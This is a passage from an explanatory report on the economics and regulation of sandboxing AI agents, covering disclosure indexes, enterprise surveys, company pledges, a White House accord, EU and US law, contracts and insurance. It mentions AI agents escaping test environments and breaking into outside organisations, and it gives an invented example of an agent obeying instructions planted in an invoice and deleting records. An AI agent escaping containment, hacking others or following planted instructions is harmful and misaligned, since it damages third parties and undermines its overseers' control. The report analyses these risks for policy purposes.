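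The companies that look hardest for accidents will appear to have the most. Anthropic discovered its breaches by reading old records that it could have left alone, and then had to pay for a larger search, an outside investigation and weeks of paused work. A competitor that never checked its records would have avoided those costs and could still claim that its sandboxes had never failed.

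## Surveys and records of voluntary practice

Accident reports mostly describe companies that looked for their own failures. Product documentation and surveys cover more firms in less depth and give some idea of what firms do when no law requires a sandbox. Companies' public promises are also evidence of whether restraint lasts once it becomes expensive.

### What developers document

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded what developers disclosed about 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. They used AI models to search for candidates, found 95 and kept those that met three sets of criteria. An agent had to work with some independence, which included making at least three tool calls on its own. It had to be publicly available, ready to use and suitable for general tasks. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, as shown, for example, by 10,000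 searches for the product or a company valuation of $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat products (including Claude Code), five agents that mainly operate a browser or a device's screen, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

Sandboxing was one of 45 topics the researchers recorded for each agent. They looked for information on where the agent runs, whether in a virtual machine, on the user's computer or somewhere else, and how that environment connects to everything outside it. They found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for nine of the 30 agents, mostly coding tools and browser agents, and no information for 17. The remaining four have some entry under sandboxing that the researchers didn't count as a sandbox or virtual machine.

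The share of agents that run in sandboxes may differ from nine out of 30, because the researchers read public documents and tried some demonstrations but didn't test what any agent could reach. They wrote "None found" when they found no information and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. For agents on a vendor's servers, they wanted details that went beyond the vendor's general infrastructure. An agent could therefore be among the 17 if its vendor routinely isolates every customer's work but says nothing more about it.

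Few developers helped fill the gaps. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

The Index lists nine of its 30 agents as having a documented sandbox, but it can't show how many others have an undocumented one. The count would be nine if 18 agents had sandboxes and half of their vendors documented them, and also if only nine agents had sandboxes and all of their vendors documented them.

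Some agents also need less containment. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for business agents, works mainly with a company's customer records and internal tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as "a natural sandbox". Perplexity's Comet browses the open web, and its users have little chance to intervene once it starts. Staufer and colleagues found no documented containment for Comet beyond defences against prompt injection. The missing information is more worrying for Comet than for Breeze, because Comet reads pages written by strangers and can act on other people's websites.

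A vendor's silence is still weak evidence that it has no sandbox, because vendors publish what their customers ask for. The researchers found documented compliance with some standard, such as a security certification, for 25 of the 30 agents. Eighteen had a programme for reporting vulnerabilities. If corporate buyers asked about sandboxes as routinely as they ask for certificates, more of the vendors with sandboxes would probably describe them.

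Test results are scarcer than descriptions of sandboxes. Staufer and colleagues found documented testing by outsiders for only three agents, and no published internal safety results for 25. The AI Agent Index reports that four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. A developer can evaluate a model thoroughly and still know little about the agent, since an agent's danger also depends on its tools and permissions.

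Documentation can also overstate protection. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety topics in the Index. But users had to turn on its documented sandbox, and a count of products doesn't measure how many people did.

### What companies report about themselves

Surveys of companies reflect actual practice more closely, but security vendors paid for many of them, and nobody checks what respondents report about their own controls.

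In one survey of companies with more than 100 employees, 35% of those with up to 1,000 employees isolated high-risk agents in sandboxes, compared with 20% of larger ones. The larger companies were also more likely to report an incident or near miss involving an agent (63%, compared with 49% of the smaller companies).

Something other than a lack of sandboxes could explain the difference, since large companies run more agents and have more staff who might notice a problem. The difference still suggests that money isn't the main obstacle to using sandboxes, because large companies can more easily afford an engineer to set them up. They may struggle because their agents connect to many older systems, each of which needs its own rules.

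OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, describes a VentureBeat survey of 108 enterprises with similar findings. In the most common production arrangement, companies either monitored agents without enforcing limits on them or enforced some limits without isolating the agents. The article cites an agent at Meta that passed every identity check in March but still exposed sensitive data to employees who had no right to see it. Identity checks establish which agent is making a request, but they don't limit the damage if an approved agent does something wrong.

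VentureBeat is a technology news outlet, so it has less reason than a security vendor to exaggerate the problem. However, it surveyed only 108 companies. Even if it had chosen them at random, a result near 50% could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction.

The vendors' surveys are larger. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 919 executives and practitioners. According to OODA Loop, 82% of executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised actions by agents, but only 21% could see what their agents were doing as they ran. The two percentages may describe different groups of respondents, but many executives still seem confident about agent behaviour that their companies can't observe.

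In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in a study commissioned by Token Security, a vendor. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports that 82% of enterprises had agents they hadn't known about, and that nearly two-thirds had had an incident involving an agent in the past year. Of the companies with incidents, 61% said that data had been exposed and 43% said that their operations had suffered. A developer may have built a sandbox into an unknown agent, but the company using it can't have chosen the sandbox's limits if it didn't know the agent was there.

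The surveys give different figures for how common incidents are. Gravitee reported 88%, the Cloud Security Alliance reported just under two-thirds, and the survey of companies with more than 100 employees produced figures between 49% and 63%, even though it also counted near misses. The surveys probably covered different kinds of companies and used different meanings of "incident", which could cover anything from a blocked request to a stolen database. None of these percentages can serve as the accident rate in an estimate of what a sandbox is worth.

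Companies say they care about isolation. In a survey by Docker, whose containers many companies would use for isolation, 40% of respondents named security as the main obstacle to building agents. Docker adds that teams want secure sandboxes even for agents that only staff use. A company with security concerns may postpone a risky agent, which is also a form of restraint, or run it without the sandbox the company says it wants. The 20% and 35% figures suggest that many companies run their agents anyway.

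### Individual users and default settings

The clearest figure for individual users comes from Anthropic's records, in which a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. Some of these sessions may run in a sandbox such as a container, where the user considers the checks unnecessary. Others may run without a sandbox on a laptop full of passwords. The figure includes both, so it gives only an upper limit on the share of sessions that start with neither protection.

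Default settings probably matter more than users' opinions of sandboxes. Codex runs in a sandbox by default, but when Staufer and colleagues compiled their Index, Claude Code users had only permission prompts unless they turned their sandbox on. A developer that changes the default could protect many users who would never install a sandbox themselves, as Anthropic did when it made the virtual machine in Claude Cowork compulsory.

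### Promises that companies can withdraw

Surveys show what companies do at one moment. It is harder to measure whether they will keep doing it, and the best available evidence is what has happened to their promises about dangerous models. Most of these promises cover more than sandboxing, but companies face the same pressure from competitors in both cases.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for developing more dangerous models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

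Only Anthropic could enforce the pledge, so it could remove the pledge without anyone else's consent. The change fits the race models, in which a company that stops alone loses the most when its rivals are close behind. Anthropic did halt some of its riskier training a few months later, after it discovered its breaches, so the change doesn't show that the company will never pause. The rewrite does show that outsiders shouldn't rely on a promise that its maker can cancel, even when the maker has built much of its reputation on safety.

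Published policies are also a poor guide to the products themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that half of the 30 agents came with a reference to a company safety framework, such as Anthropic's policy, but only four had a safety report about the agent rather than the model. They conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require it. Their evidence supports this conclusion about disclosure, but it can't show how many companies kept their promises in private.

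The promises became more ambitious in the summer and autumn of 2026. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July, but a letter from employees doesn't commit their employer to anything. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

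Matching pledges by two companies are more durable than a pledge by one if each company can see whether the other is keeping its pledge. An evaluator working inside a company could provide that information if it is allowed to publish its findings. Otherwise, a rival would have to trust the company's own account, and the company could quietly restrict its evaluator without consequence.

### The White House accord

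On September 29, 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, US President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

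Each company promised four layers of control. On December 3, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates for the four layers, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
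| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord's four layers don't mention sandboxes, according to the text quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company could try to stop its models from hacking by training them differently, monitoring them or isolating them. This freedom is sensible if the cheapest method varies, but it means a company could keep its promise and still run agents without a sandbox. The promise also applies only to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, not to a hospital or small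 software firm that uses one.

The accord is less demanding than Amodei's proposal in one respect, because the outside evaluator doesn't have to work inside the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. However, the signatories agreed to meet and develop shared standards, which would leave less room for leniency.

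Nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). On October 4 he set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its report is due around the beginning of February 2027, just after the last deadline in the table.

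Clayton has given companies mixed signals about what will happen if they fail. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that in an interview the day after the signing, he rejected a pause on more advanced models and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. By October 17 he was calling the government "the cop on the beat", and his task force was considering whether to require companies to report incidents.

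He was responding partly to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing between May and August. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat. That instruction is a stronger response than anything in the accord, but it came only after someone discovered the applications.

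By early December, the accord had produced a task force and a timetable. The timetable makes the promise easier to check, because in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, whereas in September no outsider could tell whether its controls were "robust". The dates don't prove that the companies had done nothing, since some may already have had an internal team or an outside evaluator.

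The accord may also influence companies that never signed it. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for non-signatories. If outside audits become normal, a developer without one may find it harder to argue that it took proper care. That would take years and would depend on whether the six signatories carry out the audits.

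### Restraint before and after public harm

The strongest evidence against pessimism about voluntary practice is that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted costly pauses and investigations without a legal order. A firm that cared only about short-term competition would have done less.

But these pauses came after the break-ins. OpenAI had continued its tests despite earlier warnings, and Anthropic searched its old records only after OpenAI's disclosure. The September accord, which includes a promise that models won't hack, also came after both companies' disclosures.

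In April 2026, before it knew about its own breaches, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview and began moving engineers to security work. In June, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, apparently because of concern about what they could do to computer systems. Fear of a plausible disaster can therefore prompt restraint, at least when the danger is obvious and the company would be publicly linked to it.

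Companies also adopted sandboxes without waiting for a scandal when they gained more from them than they lost. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, spared users many permission prompts. This kind of good conduct is the easiest to sustain, because a rival that drops the sandbox also loses the benefit. We can infer little from it about how companies would treat a sandbox that slows the agent down and mainly protects strangers.

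OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the most closely watched AI companies. Journalists read their reports, outside researchers examine their models, and many customers could switch to a competitor. They probably behave better after a public failure than a company whose failure nobody would notice.

The firm in the earlier example declined the lighter sandbox, which would have lowered its yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point but left it $10,000 worse off. Suppose a publicly known accident would also cost the firm $2 million in lost customers. If the public learned of every accident, the sandbox would save the firm another $20,000 a year and the firm would buy it, but it would still decline if the public learned of fewer than half. The heavier $200,000 sandbox would be a bad purchase even if every accident became public.

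### What free tools can change

Free software makes sandboxing cheaper, even for firms whose practices nobody monitors. NVIDIA offers a free tool called OpenShell, and programmers have been able to download container software for years. A small saving in labour can be enough to persuade a firm that is already close to buying a light sandbox, even if its customers would never hear about an accident.

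Public bodies can supply tools as well. The UK AISI, the government institute that tests advanced models, has released a sandboxing toolkit for evaluating agents. It found important limitations in existing sandboxes. Some, for example, could run Python code securely but kept the agent off the internet, and testers can't easily predict which tools an agent will need. The toolkit is for testing rather than everyday use, but businesses that deploy agents have a similar problem, because staff will be tempted to work outside a sandbox that blocks something essential.

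The surveys suggest that free software isn't enough by itself. Companies could already get containers for free, and most of the larger ones still didn't isolate their high-risk agents. A free sandbox still has to be maintained and still makes agents less useful. Free sandboxing software would help most if developers built it into their agents and turned it on by default, since it would then protect small firms with no security staff and large firms that don't know which agents their employees are running.

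Default settings can't stop a company that is determined to avoid them. It can choose an agent with no sandbox, or build its own from a freely available model and give it any access it likes, perhaps out of haste rather than malice. Such a company has made no public promise about sandboxing, and it won't appear in any record of incidents unless its agent harms somebody who notices and can trace the damage.

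## Laws, contracts and insurance: who is made to pay now

No general law in the EU or the United States requires businesses to run their AI agents in sandboxes. Lawmakers have mostly asked the largest developers for safety plans, tests and incident reports, while other firms are covered by the general rules on negligence and defective products. Contracts and insurance policies therefore largely determine who pays after an accident, and under them the deployer often bears most of the cost.

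### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to how people use an AI system and how powerful its model is. Several of its provisions require cybersecurity, but the only sandboxes it mentions are regulatory ones.

The Act has detailed rules for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The provider, usually the developer, must protect a high-risk system against outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. A sandbox is one way to do this. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it seems dangerous. A provider can therefore make the deployer pay for isolation by writing instructions that require the system to run in a virtual machine.

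The provider and the suppliers of its tools and components must agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs in order to comply. They negotiate the price themselves. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changes it, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties and costs.

Fixing code or sorting invoices is rarely a high-risk use, so these duties mostly don't apply to agents that do such work. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in April that agents fall mainly under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, and that the European Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup>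 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on.

In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with EU law. The code lists sandboxes among the ways to stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems or sabotaging them. This is the closest EU rules come to requiring isolation, and it applies to the developer's own machines rather than a customer's laptop.

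An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of the Act's dates in 2026. The table includes two other EU laws that affect agents.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: models with systemic risk | Developers of the most powerful models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws | Makers of software and connected devices | 11 September 2026 |
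| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring and lending | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027, moved from August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design | Makers of software and connected devices | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028, moved from August 2027 |

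White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers fast-tracked the amendment so that it would take effect before the original deadline of August 2, 2026. The law firm Cooley notes that it took effect on July 27. Companies therefore have 16 more months before they must pay for the measures required for high-risk systems. The duties on the most powerful models were already in force, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes.

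The containment failures of 2026 are the first serious test of those duties. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it's unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased. If the exemption applies, the Act wouldn't cover the best-documented containment failure so far.

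Taxpayers meanwhile pay for much of the supervision. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

### Defective products and insecure software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so its makers are strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. National laws must apply the directive to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026.

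A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses and any security rules it has to meet. A victim could argue that an agent sold with its sandbox turned off is defective, particularly if rival products have theirs on by default. The maker could reply that it explained the risk and let users turn the sandbox on. Nobody yet knows which argument judges will accept.

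The maker can't use its terms of service to escape liability to the injured person. Another party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes either, so a developer that sold a defective agent would owe an injured stranger full compensation even if the deployer had made the accident worse. This is a large change for software companies, whose contracts usually limit what they owe.

But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers. The Commission also proposed a directive to help victims prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses must still rely on their contracts and each country's ordinary negligence law.

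The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate people for it. Makers of software and connected devices must assess the risks of each product, ship it with secure default settings, limit the ways an attacker could get in, and fix flaws for as long as they support it, normally at least five years. They must usually provide security updates for free, so they pay for them first and may recover the money by charging more for the product.

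The Act doesn't name sandboxes either, but it will be hard to argue that an agent is secure by default if it starts with access to every file on a laptop. The Act is less useful for agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers, because it covers remote computing that a product needs in order to work, but not most services sold purely online.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the strictest rules and must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while public bodies check their claims.

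California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the developer's own framework. A developer whose framework promises sandboxes must therefore use them, or publish a new framework and justify the change, which makes the promise firmer than a voluntary one. But a developer that never mentions sandboxes risks no fine for not using them, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

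Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that harmed only computers wouldn't qualify on that ground. A developer might still have to report the break-in if the model had tried to get around the developer's controls by deceiving the developer, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

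New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further and, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes, introduces yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a company never built a sandbox it had promised.

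California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have rewarded developers instead of fining them. In its original form, private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models, giving their developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That defence could have persuaded developers to pay for isolation if certification required it. It would also have left victims with more of the losses that certified models caused. Tam doesn't include the bill among the state laws he describes in late 2026.

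None of these states' AI safety laws would have required the firm in the earlier example to buy its sandbox, because the firm doesn't develop powerful models. It would face only ordinary negligence claims.

### Federal drafts and the evaluators' fees

Congress has considered several bills that would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, but according to Tam, none had become law by late November 2026. The leading one is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

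Anthropic's draft bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, submit to outside evaluation and maintain "a robust security program", a company spokesperson told AFP (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*). Hashim (2026) criticizes the bill in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* but considers its provisions on security and containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act's. The policy paper behind the bill would limit the rules to companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Hospitals and small software firms that use such models would have no new duties.

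The government could block a model only if the model was foreseeably and imminently likely to cause a disaster, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused that much harm. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

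Under the arrangement described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This is a sensible way to divide the cost. A $2 million evaluation would cost a developer that earned $500 million 0.4% of its revenue, and taxpayers would pay nothing.

Developers would also choose their evaluators, who could certify themselves without meeting any government standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. A fixed fee removes the incentive to sell a favorable result in any one audit, but the evaluator still wants to be hired again, as do the auditors under the White House accord. The Commerce Department could avoid this problem by assigning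 the evaluators and billing developers.

Bullock views the draft as a whole more favourably. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that he called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If it passed in that form, the Illinois audits might never start. After the leak, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

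### Singapore's division of duties

Singapore gives more specific advice about isolation, but following it is voluntary. In January 2026, its technology regulator, IMDA, published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data, and to use self-contained environments with limited network access for risky tasks such as running code.

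Under the framework, managers set the agent's goals and limits, product teams build and test the controls, and users learn what the agent can do and when to step in. Contracts with model developers and toolmakers should state each supplier's duties. The deploying organisation remains accountable for its agents, so it pays for the sandbox by default, but it can bargain with its suppliers over the price and who pays for a failure.

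A small firm that rents an agent on standard terms has little bargaining power, so it can use the framework mainly as a checklist for choosing a product.

### The scientists' letter

On October 13, 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*. They made three recommendations in response to that summer's containment failures.

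The first proposal is that organisations which develop, deploy or test AI models capable of cyberattacks "should immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems" and "initially default to airgapping" those models. The second would create an international body to set standards for safer ways of giving such models more access, including to the internet. The third would require organisations to report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

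The signatories want the air gap to last only until the new body can recommend something less restrictive. They also accept that containment involves a trade-off. For models connected to the internet, they want the range of permitted actions to depend on how predictable the model's behavior is. Some news reports made the letter sound more political. CNA, for example, reports that the scientists called voluntary commitments insufficient, but the letter doesn't discuss them.

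The letter also doesn't discuss who would pay for the containment systems, the international body and the reporting, or who would compensate victims. Without another arrangement, each organisation would pay for its own air gap. A developer with its own data centres could set one up for testing fairly easily. A hospital or software firm would have to buy the hardware first, and would lose more of the agent's usefulness.

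The letter doesn't define which models count as capable of cyberattacks, so it's unclear how many firms the recommendation would affect. If it means only models like those that broke into Hugging Face, it would mostly affect a few laboratories and security companies. If it means any model that can find a flaw in ordinary software, it probably includes most leading coding agents, and the recommendation would halt a large business. The case for an air gap is much stronger under the narrow definition, because those models can do the most damage and their owners can best afford the cost.

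EU officials think they already have the law they need. Four days before the letter appeared, Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she said that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. An air gap would limit that access to organisations that could host the models.

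Virkkunen is right that the EU can require developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks and can fine those that don't. Her claim is less convincing for models that escape during testing, because the EU's investigation has raised doubts about whether the Act covers them. The Act also doesn't require anyone to compensate a company that an escaped model attacks.

Canada is more open to a new body. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" to oversee testing and release and to collect incident reports.

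### What the contracts move

A business that buys an agent usually accepts the developer's standard terms. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms generally limited what each company could owe a customer to the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but not against claims over damage an agent does to other people's systems. OpenAI's terms for individual users set the limit at the past year's fees or $100, whichever was greater.

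These limits partly reflect the low price of the service. A developer that earns $10 a month from a customer can't insure that customer against a $25 million accident. Customers also choose what an agent can access, and a developer can't see most of those choices. But the limit applies even when the developer could have prevented the loss more cheaply than anyone else, for example by fixing a flaw in its own sandbox. This reduces the developer's incentive to find such flaws.

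Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a "shared responsibility model". In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer's virtual machine from another's. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers passwords, network rules and whatever runs inside the machine. If a firm rents a machine for its AI agent and opens that machine to the whole internet, the firm is responsible for the resulting accident. The model assigns tasks but doesn't determine who pays damages, so Amazon's contract could limit what a customer recovered even if Amazon's own software failed.

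Large buyers can demand better terms. An opinion article in Observer urges banks, health systems and retailers to agree on common requirements for AI vendors, within the limits of competition law. Vendors would have to supply independent test results, provide evidence after an incident and correct failed controls. A buyer could suspend a vendor's agent until the vendor complied. The vendor would pay for the tests and probably recover the cost from all its customers. Small firms would get a safer product without negotiating, and would help pay for it.

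Buyers of AI systems have begun to organise through PACT AI, a group launched in the summer of 2026 to promote independent checks on these systems. Its members include the US National Retail Federation and Mount Sinai Health System. *Observer* says the group's value will depend on whether members adopt common requirements and stick to them.

The article also recommends copying ORX, an association through which banks have pooled anonymous records of their losses since 2002. Its main database holds more than a million events. A similar database for agents would supply the accident rates and costs that buyers need to judge whether a sandbox is worth the cost. However, banks share records partly because regulators make them measure such losses, and firms that deploy agents have less reason even to keep records.

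### Insurers' conditions and exclusions

Insurers can refuse to cover AI, or cover it only if a firm takes certain precautions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A firm whose insurer adopts the broadest version may have no cover under that policy if its agent damages a stranger's business. Separate cyber policies may still pay, depending on their wording.

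An insurance exclusion can encourage caution because the firm bears the whole loss itself. But it treats sandboxed and unsandboxed agents alike, and it leaves victims with nothing to collect if the firm is poor. A condition of coverage is more useful. *Observer* gives the example of insurers that demanded multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Companies installed it to stay insured.

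An insurer's condition works only if firms tell the truth about meeting it. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A firm that told its insurer that every agent ran in a sandbox could lose its cover in the same way if staff were turning the sandboxes off.

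AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is meant to give insurers something to check. Its developers took advice from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. Independent auditors verify that a firm meets the standard, and insurers have started to write policies based on it. It requires limits on what an agent can access and outside tests of whether the agent uses its tools unsafely. A sandbox can help a firm meet these requirements, though narrow permissions might also be enough.

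The vendor or deployer that wants the certificate pays for the audit, which can pay for itself if it brings cheaper insurance or more customers. Small vendors will find it harder to recover the cost because it is largely fixed. *Observer* also warns that companies have reasons to hide incidents and prefer weak standards. Insurers have some reason to resist both, because they lose money if certified agents keep causing accidents, but they may need years of claims to learn which requirements matter.

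### Following one loss

The figures and contract terms in this example are invented. An American bookkeeping firm runs an agent on an employee's laptop, and the employee has switched off the sandbox. The agent opens an invoice that contains planted instructions, follows them, and uses stored passwords to delete records. The losses total $2 million. The firm spends $200,000 on recovery, a client loses $500,000, and another company, which has no contract with the firm, loses $1.3 million.

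The firm first asks the agent's developer to pay. Their contract limits any claim to the fees the firm paid over the past year, which were $40,000. The developer pays nothing, replying that its sandbox worked and that the firm turned it off.

The client then makes a claim against the firm. Their contract limits the firm's liability to $250,000, so the client bears the other $250,000.

The other company never agreed to any limit, so it sues the firm for the full $1.3 million. It must show that the firm was careless under the Hand formula. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the company may win only if the court treats the deleted records as damaged property.

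The firm has a cyber policy that covers up to $1 million after the firm pays the first $50,000. If the policy required a sandbox, the insurer may refuse to pay. The firm can lose at most $800,000 before it goes bankrupt. The table shows who bears the $2 million, excluding legal fees.

| Who bears the loss | Insurer pays, other company wins | Insurer refuses, other company wins | Insurer pays, other company loses |
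|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Insurer | $1,000,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Bookkeeping firm | $750,000 | $800,000 | $50,000 |
| Client | $250,000 | $403,000 | $250,000 |
| Other company | $0 | $797,000 | $1,300,000 |

If the insurer refuses to pay, the firm loses only $50,000 more than it otherwise would, while the victims lose $950,000 more. The condition is meant to make the firm careful, but the victims bear almost all of the added loss when the firm breaks it. British law avoids this for car accidents by usually requiring the insurer to pay an injured third party even if the driver broke the policy's conditions. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver.

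Suppose such an accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a sandbox would cut that chance by three quarters. The sandbox would save all parties combined an average of $30,000 a year. The firm's share of that saving would be only $11,250, $12,000 or $750, depending on the column. At the labour costs assumed earlier, the sandbox would cost the firm $14,400 in the first year and $10,400 in each later year. If the other company could win in court, the firm would gain slightly from the sandbox in each year after the first. Otherwise, it would lose money every year.

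The insurer could change this by offering a discount to firms that use sandboxes. In the first column, the sandbox would save the insurer $15,000 a year, so with a $5,000 discount both the insurer and the firm would gain from the first year, provided the insurer could check that the sandbox stayed on. Without a discount, firms that use sandboxes pay part of the cost of accidents at firms that don't, because the insurer pays claims out of everyone's premiums.

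The developer might have to pay if the sandbox had been on but failed because of a flaw. The developer's contract would still limit the bookkeeping firm's claim to $40,000, but the contract wouldn't bind the other company, which could sue the developer directly for negligence. A vendor that had hosted the agent would be in the same position, and it would have a harder time blaming an employee because it ran the machine itself.

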